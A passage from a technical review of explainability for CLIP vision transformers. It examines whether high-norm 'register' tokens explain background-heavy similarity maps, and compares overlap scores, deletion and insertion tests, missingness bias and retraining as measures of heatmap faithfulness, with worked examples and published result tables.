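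Comparing classes would be a stronger test. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much accuracy each of COVAR's 33 classes loses when the background changes. If similarity maps reflect CLIP's use of context, the maps of the original photographs should put far more heat on the background for slugs and water ouzels, which lose more accuracy, than for chimpanzees and warplanes. If the maps favor the background about equally for all of these classes, the cause is something other than CLIP's use of the background.

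## Whether tokens at background positions carry global information

Swapping the background can't rule out the global-token explanation, so researchers have to test that explanation by examining what the tokens contain. They have done this in most detail for a model other than CLIP.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without text. Its attention maps had bright spots in empty parts of the picture, and the tokens at those spots had norms (vector lengths) about ten times the usual size. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of patch tokens had a norm above 150, while most were below 100. These high-norm tokens appeared on patches that looked much like their neighbours, such as patches of plain background. They occurred only in the three largest DINOv2 models.

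Darcet and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple models that predict one kind of information from a network's vectors. Some probes predicted a patch's position or its pixels from its token. Others predicted the class of the whole image from one randomly chosen token.

| DINOv2 probe | Normal token | High-norm token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% | |
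| Pixels of the patch, error | 18.38 | 25.23 | |
| ImageNet class, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Aircraft model, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Bird species (CUB), accuracy | 18.6% | 84.9% | 91.3% |

A single high-norm token, probably from the background, is enough to identify the bird's species in most photographs, though it contains little information about its own patch. The comparison with normal tokens was uneven, since many of those also came from the background. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) made a stricter comparison with a token from the centre of the picture, where the object usually is. In a smaller DINOv2 model, the central token gave the right ImageNet class 73.3% of the time, while a high-norm token did so 84.5% of the time.

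Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models reuse the tokens of uninformative patches to store and process information about the whole image. They retrained the models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the picture. The high-norm tokens disappeared from the patches, and a register held about as much information about the image's class as those tokens had.

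This probing result is the best evidence from any vision transformer that some tokens carry global information. But a probe shows only that the information is present in a token, not that the model uses it.

### The same tokens in CLIP

None of those probing results concern CLIP. Darcet and colleagues show that OpenCLIP has high-norm tokens and that training with registers removes them. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (accuracy using only label texts, without further training) was about the same without registers (59.9%) as with them (60.1%).

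Wang, Yan and Kang (2025), in *Rethinking the Global Knowledge of CLIP in Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, provide the closest equivalent for OpenAI's CLIP. Like Shao and colleagues, they identify global tokens by attention instead of norm. In ViT-B/16 these emerge around layer 6. They classified each image using its class token, then using its patch tokens, and counted how often the labels agreed:

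| Tokens used | VOC | Context | ADE20K | Cityscapes | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random non-global token | 44.3% | 36.5% | 29.6% | 53.1% | 23.1% |
| All non-global tokens, averaged | 51.6% | 53.6% | 55.7% | 80.4% | 47.1% |
| All global tokens, averaged | 75.0% | 71.4% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 66.4% |

This test compares tokens with label texts directly, without a trained probe, so the information must already be in a form that CLIP can match with words. The fairest comparison is between the two averages, and the average for global tokens is higher on every dataset. Cityscapes contains only street scenes, so the class token may give nearly all of its images the same label, which would make agreement easy. That is less likely on VOC, which has 20 varied classes.

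So some CLIP tokens seem to summarise the picture. But they may have got that information from the class token, since patches can also attend to it.

### The neurons that create high-norm tokens

Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause of high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. The large norms appear after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and the class token begins to attend very strongly to these tokens immediately afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons (single numbers inside that network) are consistently very active at these positions.

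Jiang and colleagues found such neurons automatically by averaging each neuron's activity at high-norm positions over many images and keeping the ten with the highest averages in layers up to the fifth. They call these register neurons. To move the high-norm tokens, they copy each register neuron's highest activity in the image to a position of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm and the attention move to the chosen position. Doing the same with random neurons has little effect.

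The chosen position can also be an extra token outside the picture, which makes a register without any retraining. With this extra token, the map of the class token's attention in the last layer outlined objects better, with mIoU rising from 34.7 to 40.0, though pixel accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. The effect on zero-shot ImageNet accuracy depends on what replaces the high-norm tokens:

| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Accuracy |
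|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.3% |
| High-norm tokens moved to an added token | 71.3% |
| Register neurons set to zero | 55.6% |
| Register neurons set to zero, fixed substitute added to attention | 71.3% |

Accuracy falls by 15.7 points without these tokens, so the model relies on them, but their position in the picture doesn't matter.

### A summary of the picture or a constant

The last row of that table is evidence against the global-token explanation. Jiang and colleagues made the substitute by averaging the added token's keys and values over 1,000 images, then used the same averages for every image. These averages can't carry information specific to any one image, yet they restored all of the lost accuracy. In this model, the high-norm tokens therefore seem to matter because they provide a constant input to attention, not because they summarize the image.

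The test measures accuracy, so the raw cosine may still have changed. The class token might also have obtained the same information from elsewhere once the high-norm tokens were replaced with a constant. But if those tokens had been its main source of information about the bird, replacing them should have reduced accuracy at least somewhat.

Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, reached a similar conclusion for ViT-B/16. They found that the "abnormal" tokens have only a few highly active channels and are nearly identical to each other, with cosine similarity above 0.98 even across different images. They think these tokens encode some global information but act mainly as a bias, a constant that helps align the image with text.

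A cosine of 0.98 still leaves some room for information about the image. If each token consists of a part common to all tokens and a part of its own at right angles to everything else, its own part is about 14% of its length. In a token ten times as long as a normal one, as in DINOv2, that part is longer than a normal token. CLIP rescales tokens before each layer, which shrinks that part, but it could still be enough to determine which label matches best. This may be how the tokens can be nearly constant and still give the same label as the class token.

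The constant part fits Li and colleagues' account of the hot spots, in which features unrelated to the named object match all texts alike. A token that is nearly the same in every image will have nearly the same cosine with "water ouzel" in every image, whether or not the bird is present. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar for SigLIP, another model that matches images with text. Its method draws heatmaps from the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weights. The paper's supplement describes background regions that lit up in SigLIP whatever the prompt, with every heatmap method tried. Bousselham and colleagues removed these regions by drawing a second map for the prompt "a photo of" and blanking out every place where that map exceeded 0.8.

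Either account could explain why the spots stay in place when the text changes and why the map is hot even for an empty text, because CLIP computes its patch tokens without the text. A better test would be to apply Li and colleagues' subtraction step alone, leaving CLIP's attention unchanged. If a spot on the lake holds a summary of the picture, some heat should remain because the spot should match "water ouzel" better than most other labels, whereas most of the heat should disappear if the spot holds only a constant.

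### A token's position and the origin of its information

A red square on the water marks the position of a token that matches the text. We can conclude that the water matched the text only if we also know that the token's information came from the water.

Even the positions of high-norm tokens are partly arbitrary. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) ran CLIP on two crops of the same picture, one shifted by a single patch across and down. The high-norm tokens often moved to other places within the area the crops share, although the pixels there are identical. To turn one crop's pattern into the other's in ViT-B/16, the attention on these tokens would have to move 5.4 patches on average, compared with 2.5 for the attention on normal tokens. Some of that difference is to be expected, because matching a few isolated peaks takes longer moves than matching a smooth spread. Still, if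 a highlighted spot on a lake moves to another part of the lake when the frame shifts by 16 pixels, the water under it can't be what caused the highlight.

Jiang and colleagues show that a high-norm token also loses its own patch's content. They used photographs of objects with a misleading word written on them, which made OpenAI's CLIP choose the written word 50.5% of the time. When they moved the high-norm tokens onto the writing, leaving its pixels in place, the rate fell to 7.5%, almost the same as when they painted over the writing (7.6%).

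Researchers, like readers of heatmaps, can mistake a token's position for the source of its information. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) argues, against Darcet and colleagues, that high-norm tokens mostly carry texture and background structure, while registers carry meaning. The evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder. A second model labelled each of its features by describing the patches where that feature was most active. But high-norm tokens usually lie on plain background, so a description of the patch will mention plain background whatever the token holds. The paper checks for bias in the labels by mapping the activations, which come from DINOv2, into CLIP's space, and the result agrees. This supports the finding, but it isn't direct evidence about CLIP's own tokens.

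Registers would clean up the map without solving this problem. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that if a model takes its global information from registers instead of patches, that information may be harder to trace to a place in the picture.

### A few spots or the whole lake

A rough calculation shows that a few high-norm tokens can't explain a map that favours the whole background. If CLIP has the same share of these tokens as DINOv2, about 2%, a grid of 196 patches contains four. If the object covers a quarter of the picture, 147 patches are background. If all four high-norm tokens are among them with the highest possible value of 1, and the other background patches are no hotter than the object, the four can raise the background's average by at most 4/147, or 2.7 points on the mSC scale. For an object that fills three quarters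 of the picture, the limit is about 8 points. Both limits are well below the gaps of 17 to 23 points that Li and colleagues measured for ViT-B/16. The high-norm tokens would also tend to make the gap look smaller, because they set the top of the scale during normalisation and so compress the differences between all the other patches.

The 2% figure is uncertain for CLIP. Researchers define these tokens by norm, attention or sparsity, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the 2% of tokens with the largest norms in each model, which fixes their share in advance. But there would have to be several times as many of these tokens to produce the whole gap directly.

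The high-norm tokens could still have an indirect effect. Zhou and colleagues found that nearly every patch attends strongly to them in the deeper layers, so the information they hold can spread across the image, but it would reach the bird as well as the water. The heatmap would be redder over the water only if the water patches took in more of this information than the bird patches did, or had less information of their own to dilute it. The second is plausible for open water, but nobody seems to have measured it.

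Jiang and colleagues' fixed substitute can test this because it cuts off any image-specific information that the high-norm tokens might spread. If the similarity map still highlights the background with the substitute in place, that information isn't the cause. Moving the tokens outside the picture would be a weaker test, since every patch could still take information from them.

Other evidence also suggests that inverted maps have a different cause. CLIP's ResNets produce them too, although they don't have patch tokens that exchange information through self-attention in every layer. Ro and colleagues found raised norms across many background patches in one CLIP model, ViT-L/14 at a resolution of 336 pixels. The raised norms remained after they removed the features whose positions were unstable, and they attribute the norms to features that respond to background locally. These tokens may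 therefore be describing the background rather than storing global information.

Ordinary background tokens could still hold weaker global information, since even a random non-global token matched the class token's label 44.3% of the time on VOC. But Wang, Yan and Kang didn't separate tokens on the object from tokens off it, and a token on a bird can give the label "bird" without containing any information about the rest of the picture. Repeating their comparison with only background tokens would be the most direct test of whether tokens across the whole lake carry information about the bird.

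### Why deleting pixels and blocking tokens can disagree

Suppose a high-norm token has formed on a patch of open water. Painting the patch grey may hardly change the score, because a high-norm token can form just as easily on a plain grey square, or somewhere else in the image. Leaving the pixels alone but stopping other tokens from attending to that token may lower the score. Together, these results would mean that the score depended on the token but not on the water's appearance. A heatmap that highlights the patch could therefore fail the first test and pass the second without either test being faulty.

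The second result wouldn't even show that the token held information about the bird. Suppose the class token gives 0.6 of its attention to the high-norm token, 0.3 to the bird and 0.1 to the rest of the water, and that the high-norm token's value is zero. The high-norm token contributes nothing to the output but still takes up attention. Blocking it raises the other weights to 0.75 and 0.25, so the layer adds two and a half times as much to the class token as before, and the score can change a lot.

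There is some evidence that CLIP's high-norm tokens work like this. Darcet and colleagues noticed that OpenCLIP's value vectors showed no trace of the high-norm spots, although its queries and keys did. They suggest that the value matrix filters them out, but they base this on looking at example maps. Bousselham and colleagues also state that register-like tokens have high attention but almost no gradient, though the *LeGrad* supplement gives no figures for this. Their result would follow if the values contribute little. With $g$ for the gradient of the score with respect to the layer's output at token $i$, the gradient for an attention weight is

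$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_{ij}}=g\cdot v_j$$

This is close to zero whenever the value $v_j$ is small or unrelated to the text, however much attention the token gets. The formula gives the effect of changing one weight while the rest stay fixed, whereas blocking a token also changes the other weights. So a gradient map can leave out a token that a blocking method marks as important. According to the *LeGrad* supplement, methods that rely more on the attention weights, such as that of Chefer and colleagues, tend to show the spots.

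Agarwal and colleagues' CCI, which blocks one cluster of patches at a time, could therefore count a high-norm token as background evidence. Blocking from the first layer doesn't fully prevent this, because the feed-forward networks still run. The register neurons can still fire at a blocked position and produce a high-norm token that no other token can use. The drop in score would then reflect the loss of both the water's content and the constant that attention normally draws on, but CCI would attribute the whole drop to the water.

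How often this happens depends on how the tokens are clustered. High-norm tokens resemble each other far more than they resemble normal tokens, so they may form their own cluster, which would appear as scattered spots. If they are grouped with the open water, the whole lake turns red on the map. For the water ouzel, the drop in accuracy on new backgrounds is better evidence of context use than the CCI map, because those backgrounds, such as a railway track or a living room, also have plain patches where high-norm tokens can form.

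Researchers could resolve the ambiguity by moving the high-norm activations into an added token before running CCI, and never blocking that token. Any drop in score would then come from losing the patches' own information. If the lake stayed red, CLIP was using information from the water positions. If it faded, the lake was red in the original map because CCI had blocked tokens that were acting as registers, not because it had removed evidence in the water.

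## What overlap scores and deletion tests each measure

Li and colleagues judged heatmaps by how well they overlapped with hand-drawn object masks. Agarwal and colleagues used a deletion test, in which they destroyed the highlighted pixels and checked whether CLIP still chose the right label. If a heatmap for a photo of a bird highlights the lake instead of the bird, it will fail the comparison with masks. But if CLIP relied on the lake to choose its label, the same heatmap should do well on the deletion test. Much of the dispute over highlighted backgrounds is about which test to trust.

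### Overlap scores

An overlap score needs only a heatmap and a mask. For the IoU, researchers pick a threshold $t$ and keep the set $P_t$ of all pixels with a value of at least $t$. With $G$ for the object's mask,

$$\text{IoU}_t=\frac{|P_t\cap G|}{|P_t\cup G|}$$

and the mIoU averages this over images and labels. To find the best threshold for each image, *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022), an early paper on ECLIP, searches in steps of 0.01. A high mIoU then means that some threshold turns the map into a good outline of the object. A low mIoU can't tell pure noise from a map that is perfectly upside down, because the best threshold for either usually marks nearly the whole picture.

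The mSC can, which is one reason Li and colleagues introduced it. It needs no threshold:

$$\text{mSC}=100\cdot\underset{\text{classes}}{\text{mean}}\;\underset{\text{images}}{\text{mean}}\left(\overline{M}_{G}-\overline{M}_{\neg G}\right)$$

The bars stand for averages of the normalised map, over the object's pixels and over all the others. (The formula in the 2023 paper could also mean that both sums are divided by the area of the whole picture, in which case even a flat map would get a negative value whenever the object was small. But when Li and colleagues reversed the maps for ResNet-50, −26.50 became exactly 26.50, and the values for the other three datasets mirrored each other too. That only works if they divided each sum by the area of its own region.)

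Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game, which looks only at the hottest point on the map. If that point lies on the named object, it counts as a hit:

$$\text{Acc}=\frac{\#\text{hits}}{\#\text{hits}+\#\text{misses}}$$

They calculated the accuracy for each category and averaged the results. They also widened every outline by 15 pixels so that very coarse maps weren't at a disadvantage. A high accuracy means less than it seems to, because photographers tend to put things in the middle. Always pointing at the centre of the picture scores 69.5% on VOC 2007 and 27.7% on COCO. On the harder pictures, where the object is small and another kind of object is present, this strategy still scores 42.6% and 19.4%.

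Different overlap scores can also rank the same methods differently. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their own method on GoogleNet, an image classifier. The version that subtracts what a category shares with everything else scored higher in the pointing game on VOC, with 85.1% against 79.3% for the plain version. But it did worse at drawing a box around the main object in ImageNet pictures, with an error rate of 57.0% against 38.7%. The subtracting version tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for pointing but leaves the box too small.

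None of these formulas includes the model's output, so once the heatmap exists, you can calculate all of them without CLIP. A high overlap score shows that the map marks the object. To conclude that the map is faithful, you also need separate evidence that the model relied on the object.

Zhang and colleagues interpret two similar maps differently. Their map for "sink" marked the faucet, which they call a failure and explain by saying that faucets and sinks often appear together. Their map for "father" mostly marked a child, which they take as a sign of what the classifier had learned about fathers. The classifier may well have used the faucet as evidence for a sink in the same way. But their main aim was to locate things with a classifier, and for that purpose marking the faucet is a mistake whatever the classifier used.

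### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, objected that overlap scores can penalise a correct heatmap, and they proposed an alternative. Their example is a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognised the car partly by the road, a map that marks the road is correct but scores lower against a box around the car.

They proposed two tests that use the model. Both take the map as a ranking of the picture's regions. Deletion removes the regions from the top of the ranking downward and records the model's output after each step. If the map found what the output depends on, the output should fall quickly. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred picture and adds the regions back in the same order, so the output should rise quickly. With $s_0$ for the output at the start, $s_k$ for the output after $k$ of $n$ equal steps, and straight lines between them,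 the area under either curve is

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{s_{k-1}+s_k}{2}$$

A good heatmap has a low area under the deletion curve and a high area under the insertion curve. Samek and colleagues had proposed a test that removes regions in a heatmap's order slightly earlier, in 2016, as Jain, Salman and colleagues recount in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022).

A good result in a deletion test supports the claim that the output depends on the regions the map ranks highest. It doesn't support the map's values, because the test uses only their order. Two maps that rank all the regions in the same order get the same score, even if one gives the bird 0.9 and the water 1 while the other gives them 0.01 and 1.

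### One picture, opposite verdicts

Suppose CLIP scores the lake picture at 0.25 for "water ouzel", and suppose we know where the score came from. A base of 0.15 would be there whatever the picture showed. The bird adds 0.04, the water adds 0.06, and the sky and the bank add nothing. All four regions are the same size, and removing one lowers the score by exactly what it added.

Map B shows these contributions correctly. After normalisation the water has a value of 1, the bird 0.67, and the sky and bank 0. Map A is the same except that the values for the bird and the water are swapped.

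Deletion with map A removes the bird first and the water second, so the score runs 0.25, 0.21, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15. Neighbouring values average 0.23, 0.18, 0.15 and 0.15, which gives an area of 0.1775. With map B, the score runs 0.25, 0.19, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, and the area is 0.1725. For insertion, the score rises from 0.15 to 0.19 and then 0.25 with map A, and from 0.15 to 0.21 and then 0.25 with map B.

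| Measure | Map A, bird first | Map B, water first | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | miss | A |
| IoU at the best threshold | 1.00 | 0.50 | A |
| Score contrast, as in mSC | 78 | 33 | A |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.1775 | 0.1725 | B |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.2225 | 0.2275 | B |

Map B is the true one, and all three overlap scores prefer map A.

The margins in the last two rows are small because most of each area comes from the base, which no ranking can change. The worst possible order, with the sky and bank first, then the bird, then the water, has a deletion area of 0.2275, so map A's score is ten elevenths of the way from the worst result to the best. That score fairly reflects map A's ranking, which is nearly correct but has two consecutive regions in the wrong order. Map B scores zero in the pointing game.

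Map B also has a positive score contrast, although the water is its hottest region. The water is only a third of the background, and the cold sky and bank pull the average down. The water would have to contribute more than three times as much as the bird for a faithful map of this picture to have a negative contrast. Context use can therefore easily make a faithful map fail the pointing game, but it must be much stronger to produce a negative mSC like that of raw similarity maps.

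The two deletion areas and the two insertion areas contain the same information in this example. When contributions add up and both tests use the same fill, the amount of score deletion has removed after $k$ steps equals the amount insertion has restored, so the two areas for any map sum to the full score plus the base, a total of 0.40 here. If a method does well in one test and badly in the other, either the regions interact or the fills differ.

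### Tracking the score or the label

Petsiuk and colleagues tracked the probability of the predicted class. A deletion test on CLIP could track any of several quantities, including the score itself. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) sets a precedent for that kind of choice by tracking the similarity between an original detection and what the detector finds in the damaged picture. Agarwal and colleagues track accuracy, meaning how often the right label stays first or in the top five.

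The choice can reverse the result. In the lake picture, suppose the score for "black swan" is 0.235, made up of a base of 0.155, 0.02 from the bird and 0.06 from the water. "Water ouzel" scores higher, at 0.25. Removing the water leaves "water ouzel" ahead by 0.190 to 0.175, but removing the bird puts "black swan" ahead by 0.215 to 0.210. If a right label counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the deletion area is 0.125 for map A and 0.375 for map B. Map A now wins, because the water raised both scores equally and so did not affect which was higher.

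Both verdicts are correct, because map B shows where the score came from and map A shows what decided the label. But a heatmap drawn for a single CLIP score can do worse on an accuracy-based test and still explain that score correctly.

Agarwal and colleagues' version of the tests also stops early. Each of their 100 steps changes about 0.5% of the pixels, roughly the number in one patch, so the last step leaves about half the picture unchanged and they test only the top half of each ranking.

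### What the removal does to the picture

In the example, removing the water took away 0.06 and changed nothing else. In a real photograph, something has to replace the water. Petsiuk and colleagues list a constant colour, a blur and a crop as options, and note that any of them can introduce false evidence. For example, a classifier may label an oval region on a flat grey canvas as a balloon. They therefore started the insertion test from a heavily blurred copy of the picture.

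For deletion, RISE fills pixels with a constant colour rather than blurring them, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred patch contained. Its stated aim is to fool the classifier as quickly as possible. This is slightly worrying in a test of faithfulness, because the fill that lowers the output fastest may do so by adding something misleading. A fill can also hide too little. If a heatmap outlines a bird precisely, deletion may leave a bird-shaped hole, and CLIP could still get some information from the shape.

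Agarwal and colleagues use random noise for deletion and a blank canvas for insertion, which is the option that Petsiuk and colleagues avoided. So their evaluation depends on a fill, although they designed their mapping method to avoid one. (There is an advantage to this, since the method's good results don't come from using the same operation twice.)

Jain and colleagues measured how severe missingness bias can be, meaning errors that come from how a model reacts to the missing parts of an image instead of from what remains. They blacked out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in images given to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. As more squares disappeared, the model's predictions drifted toward a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". By the time a quarter of the picture was black, the predictions had little to do with the original one. The prediction also changed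 quickly when they removed the *least* relevant squares first.

They then checked whether a deletion test could still recognise a good explanation. They used LIME, a method that hides various sets of regions and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. For the same ResNet they compared four kinds of explanation:

- LIME explanations of that ResNet
- LIME explanations of an identical network trained from a different random start
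- LIME explanations of a vision transformer
- random explanations

Removing the top-ranked regions changed the ResNet's prediction at about the same rate for all four. A test that can't distinguish a real explanation from a random one can't help us choose between map A and map B.

A fill can do some damage without hiding which map is better. If the fill lowered the output by the same amount for every removed square, it would affect every ranking equally, and the better map would still come out ahead. The problem arises when the damage is large enough to change the label almost at once, because the ranking then has nothing left to affect. Tracking CLIP's raw score should be less vulnerable to this problem than tracking its label.

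Vision transformers can avoid the fill because they take a set of tokens and can run with some left out. Jain and colleagues did this with a small transformer, and its own LIME explanations clearly beat the other three kinds. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives similar examples and concludes that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias. That conclusion goes a bit too far for CLIP, because both papers compare the transformers with ResNet-50, and Jain and colleagues trained theirs as ordinary ImageNet classifiers. LIME also built the transformer's explanations by dropping tokens, as the test did, which must have helped them win.

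For CLIP, dropping tokens before the first layer has an advantage over blocking attention to them, which is the method Agarwal and colleagues' CCI uses. If a high-norm token would have formed on the open water, the encoder can instead form it on one of the remaining patches, where other tokens can still attend to it.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image and stays close to it for a while, whereas insertion starts from a black image that resembles nothing in the training data. It also finds that insertion rewards maps that spread their heat widely, while deletion rewards sharp ones. RISE did best in its insertion tests and the paper's own method did best in deletion, so preferring deletion favors the paper's own method. The argument still holds for the early steps of deletion, but by the last steps of a full test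 the image is as empty as the one insertion starts from.

### Retraining the model

If a deletion test may mislead because the model has never seen pictures with missing pixels, one remedy is to train it on such pictures. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They remove the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, train new copies of the model on the altered pictures, and measure how much accuracy falls. A model trained on pictures with black squares shouldn't mistake the squares for an object such as a crossword puzzle.

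Jain and colleagues tried a simpler version, removing a random half of the patches during training. The deletion test could then distinguish the retrained ResNet's own explanations from the other three kinds. The transformer's results barely changed, so Jain and colleagues consider retraining unnecessary for transformers that drop tokens.

Retraining CLIP is hard because its training set is so large. The bigger problem is that the retrained model may rely on different parts of a picture than the original did. Suppose the original CLIP scored the lake picture mostly on the water. If the training pictures no longer show the water, a new CLIP will learn to recognise the bird, and its accuracy may hardly drop. ROAR would then rate the water as unimportant. It tests whether a model can learn from the rest of the picture, which is worth knowing but doesn't show what the original model used.

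### Measures that rank explanations differently

Even with a perfect way to remove regions, the tests can contradict each other, because the effect of removing one region can depend on which others remain. Suppose the lake picture scores 0.25 when at least one of the bird and the water is visible, and 0.15 when neither is. Map C ranks the regions as bird, sky, bank, water, and Map D ranks them as sky, bird, water, bank.

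| | Map C | Map D | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.2375 | 0.2125 | D |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.2375 | 0.2125 | C |

Map C does well on insertion because the bird alone restores the full score. It does poorly on deletion because the score stays high until the water is removed, and map C ranks the water last. Map D ranks the sky first, although the sky doesn't affect the score, and still has the best deletion result because its order removes both the bird and the water sooner.

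Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, have a name for this. Two measures $F$ and $F'$ are "rank-non-equivalent" if there is some model output with two explanations $e$ and $e'$ such that

$$e\succ_F e'\quad\text{and}\quad e'\succ_{F'} e$$

where $\succ_F$ means that $F$ rates the explanation on the left as more faithful. They prove it for three measures by constructing a small model with four features and a score of 20. Infidelity checks whether an explanation's values predict how the score changes. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only the top features remain, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls without them. They take the top two features in each case:

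| Values given to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations is the best by one measure. The one in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it comes last on the other two.

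Shanklin and colleagues don't think one of these measures must be the correct one. Red on the bird in a heatmap could mean that the score would fall without the bird, or that the bird alone would be enough to produce it, and one can be true of a region without the other. In their analysis, a measure of faithfulness consists of a choice of altered inputs to compare with the original, a rule for what counts as a good response from the model, and a way of combining the results. They break down eight existing measures in this way, including insertion and a close relative of deletion. They argue that people should justify each choice by what the explanation is for.

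Shanklin and colleagues' main example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected credit applicants. One way to choose the reasons given in the notice is to compare the applicant with an approved reference profile. They argue that this profile should be close to the borderline for approval, because the notice has to explain why the lender said no instead of yes.

For heatmaps, the fill that replaces a deleted region serves as the reference profile. Replacing the lake with noise compares the picture with one that nobody would ever take. Replacing it with a car park or a lawn is a better test of whether CLIP will recognise dippers away from water. To find out why CLIP ranked "water ouzel" above "black swan", a tester should track the difference between the two labels' scores.

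The interaction problem also arises in the credit example. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy borrowing raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects evenly gives the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But fixing either of the first two factors would have lowered the score by 4, more than fixing either of the listed reasons. Similarly, if the bird and the water raised CLIP's score only in combination, a map that split the effect between them would understate how much removing either one would lower the score.

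This argument seems right, but some disagreements come from measurement errors rather than defensible choices about what faithfulness means. One example is a ResNet calling a half-black image of a flatworm a crossword puzzle. Shanklin and colleagues allow for such errors, and they admit that the way of removing features could count as either a choice or a source of error.

Their analysis also rules out overlap scores as measures of faithfulness, because one of its conditions is that the assessment must depend on the model's output. The mIoU, the mSC and the pointing game don't use that output, so by that standard they measure something else and aren't an alternative to deletion tests.

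### Masks with a known right answer

Overlap scores are good evidence when researchers know that the model used the region inside the mask. One way to ensure this is to modify the dataset so that a model can reach high accuracy only by relying on features the researchers have chosen. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), by Yilun Zhou, Serena Booth and colleagues, presents a benchmark built this way.

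In a simple test, researchers could randomly shuffle the labels on a set of bird photographs, so that nothing in the pictures predicts them. They would then add a small coloured mark to each picture, with a different colour for each label. If a model trained on these pictures labels new marked pictures correctly, it must be using the marks. A faithful heatmap should therefore highlight the mark, and one that highlights the bird instead is wrong, even if it looks sensible.

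The artificial images that Schaffer and colleagues made come close to this, since the noise around each object couldn't help a model recognise the object. A map that highlights the noise is therefore wrong about which pixels mattered, even if it correctly shows which tokens held the information, so an overlap score can fairly count it as an error.

Another way, which requires no retraining, is to check afterwards what an existing model used. When Jiang and colleagues painted over the misleading written words in their photographs, CLIP chose those words far less often. In the pictures where CLIP's answer changed, the writing caused the mistake, so a mask of the writing is a fair standard for heatmaps of the wrong label. Painting over the words also involves a fill, but damage from the fill can't easily explain why CLIP's answer became correct.

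The same reasoning partly justifies using ordinary object masks. In Agarwal and colleagues' COVAR pictures, CLIP recognised chimpanzees and warplanes about as well on new backgrounds as on the original ones. This is independent evidence that the object determines the label for these classes, so a map meant to explain the label is probably wrong if it highlights the background. There is no such evidence for water ouzels, so a single mSC averaged over both kinds of class includes some for which the object mask is not a fair test.

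Even with a known right answer, the choice of overlap score matters. A model that has to use the bird may need only its beak. A faithful map would then mark the beak, which would win the pointing game but get a poor IoU against the whole bird. A planted mark is small enough to reduce this problem, but its position must vary. If it always appears in the background, a method that favours backgrounds will look faithful, and if it always appears on the object, a method that simply outlines objects will look faithful too. With written words, researchers could put the same word on the bird in half of the pictures and on the water in the other half, then check that the heat for that word moves with it.

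## Whether fixes tuned for segmentation lose faithfulness

Li et al. justified CLIP Surgery mainly by how well its heatmaps match object masks, which doesn't show whether the repair made them more or less faithful. Deletion and insertion tests can help answer this question because they don't use masks. Zhao et al. and Agarwal et al. have both published such scores for a range of CLIP methods.

### Overlap and deletion scores side by side

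Zhao and colleagues ran both tests with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, recording how often CLIP still chose the right label. They repeated them on COCO, where CLIP has to find the right full caption for each damaged picture. Agarwal and colleagues later added CCI, which blocks one cluster of patches at a time.

The comparison includes CLIP Surgery and an older fix, MaskCLIP, from *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* (2022). MaskCLIP skips the attention step in CLIP's last attention layer and sends each patch's value vector through the remaining linear layers, so every patch has its own vector to compare with the text.

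The last two columns are overlap scores that Zhao and colleagues measured on 12,419 ImageNet pictures with object masks. Higher scores are better, except for deletion, where lower is better.

| Method | ImageNet deletion | ImageNet insertion | COCO deletion | COCO insertion | Pointing game | Mask IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.3831 | 0.2492 | 0.1923 | 0.1544 | 12.2% | 0.1% |
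| Grad-CAM | 0.3417 | 0.2682 | 0.2161 | 0.1152 | 18.5% | 12.5% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.3356 | 0.3611 | 0.1982 | 0.2097 | 47.1% | 8.9% |
| MaskCLIP | 0.2848 | 0.3335 | 0.1516 | 0.1891 | 40.4% | 24.8% |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.3115 | 0.3832 | 0.2381 | 0.1771 | 57.6% | 34.7% |
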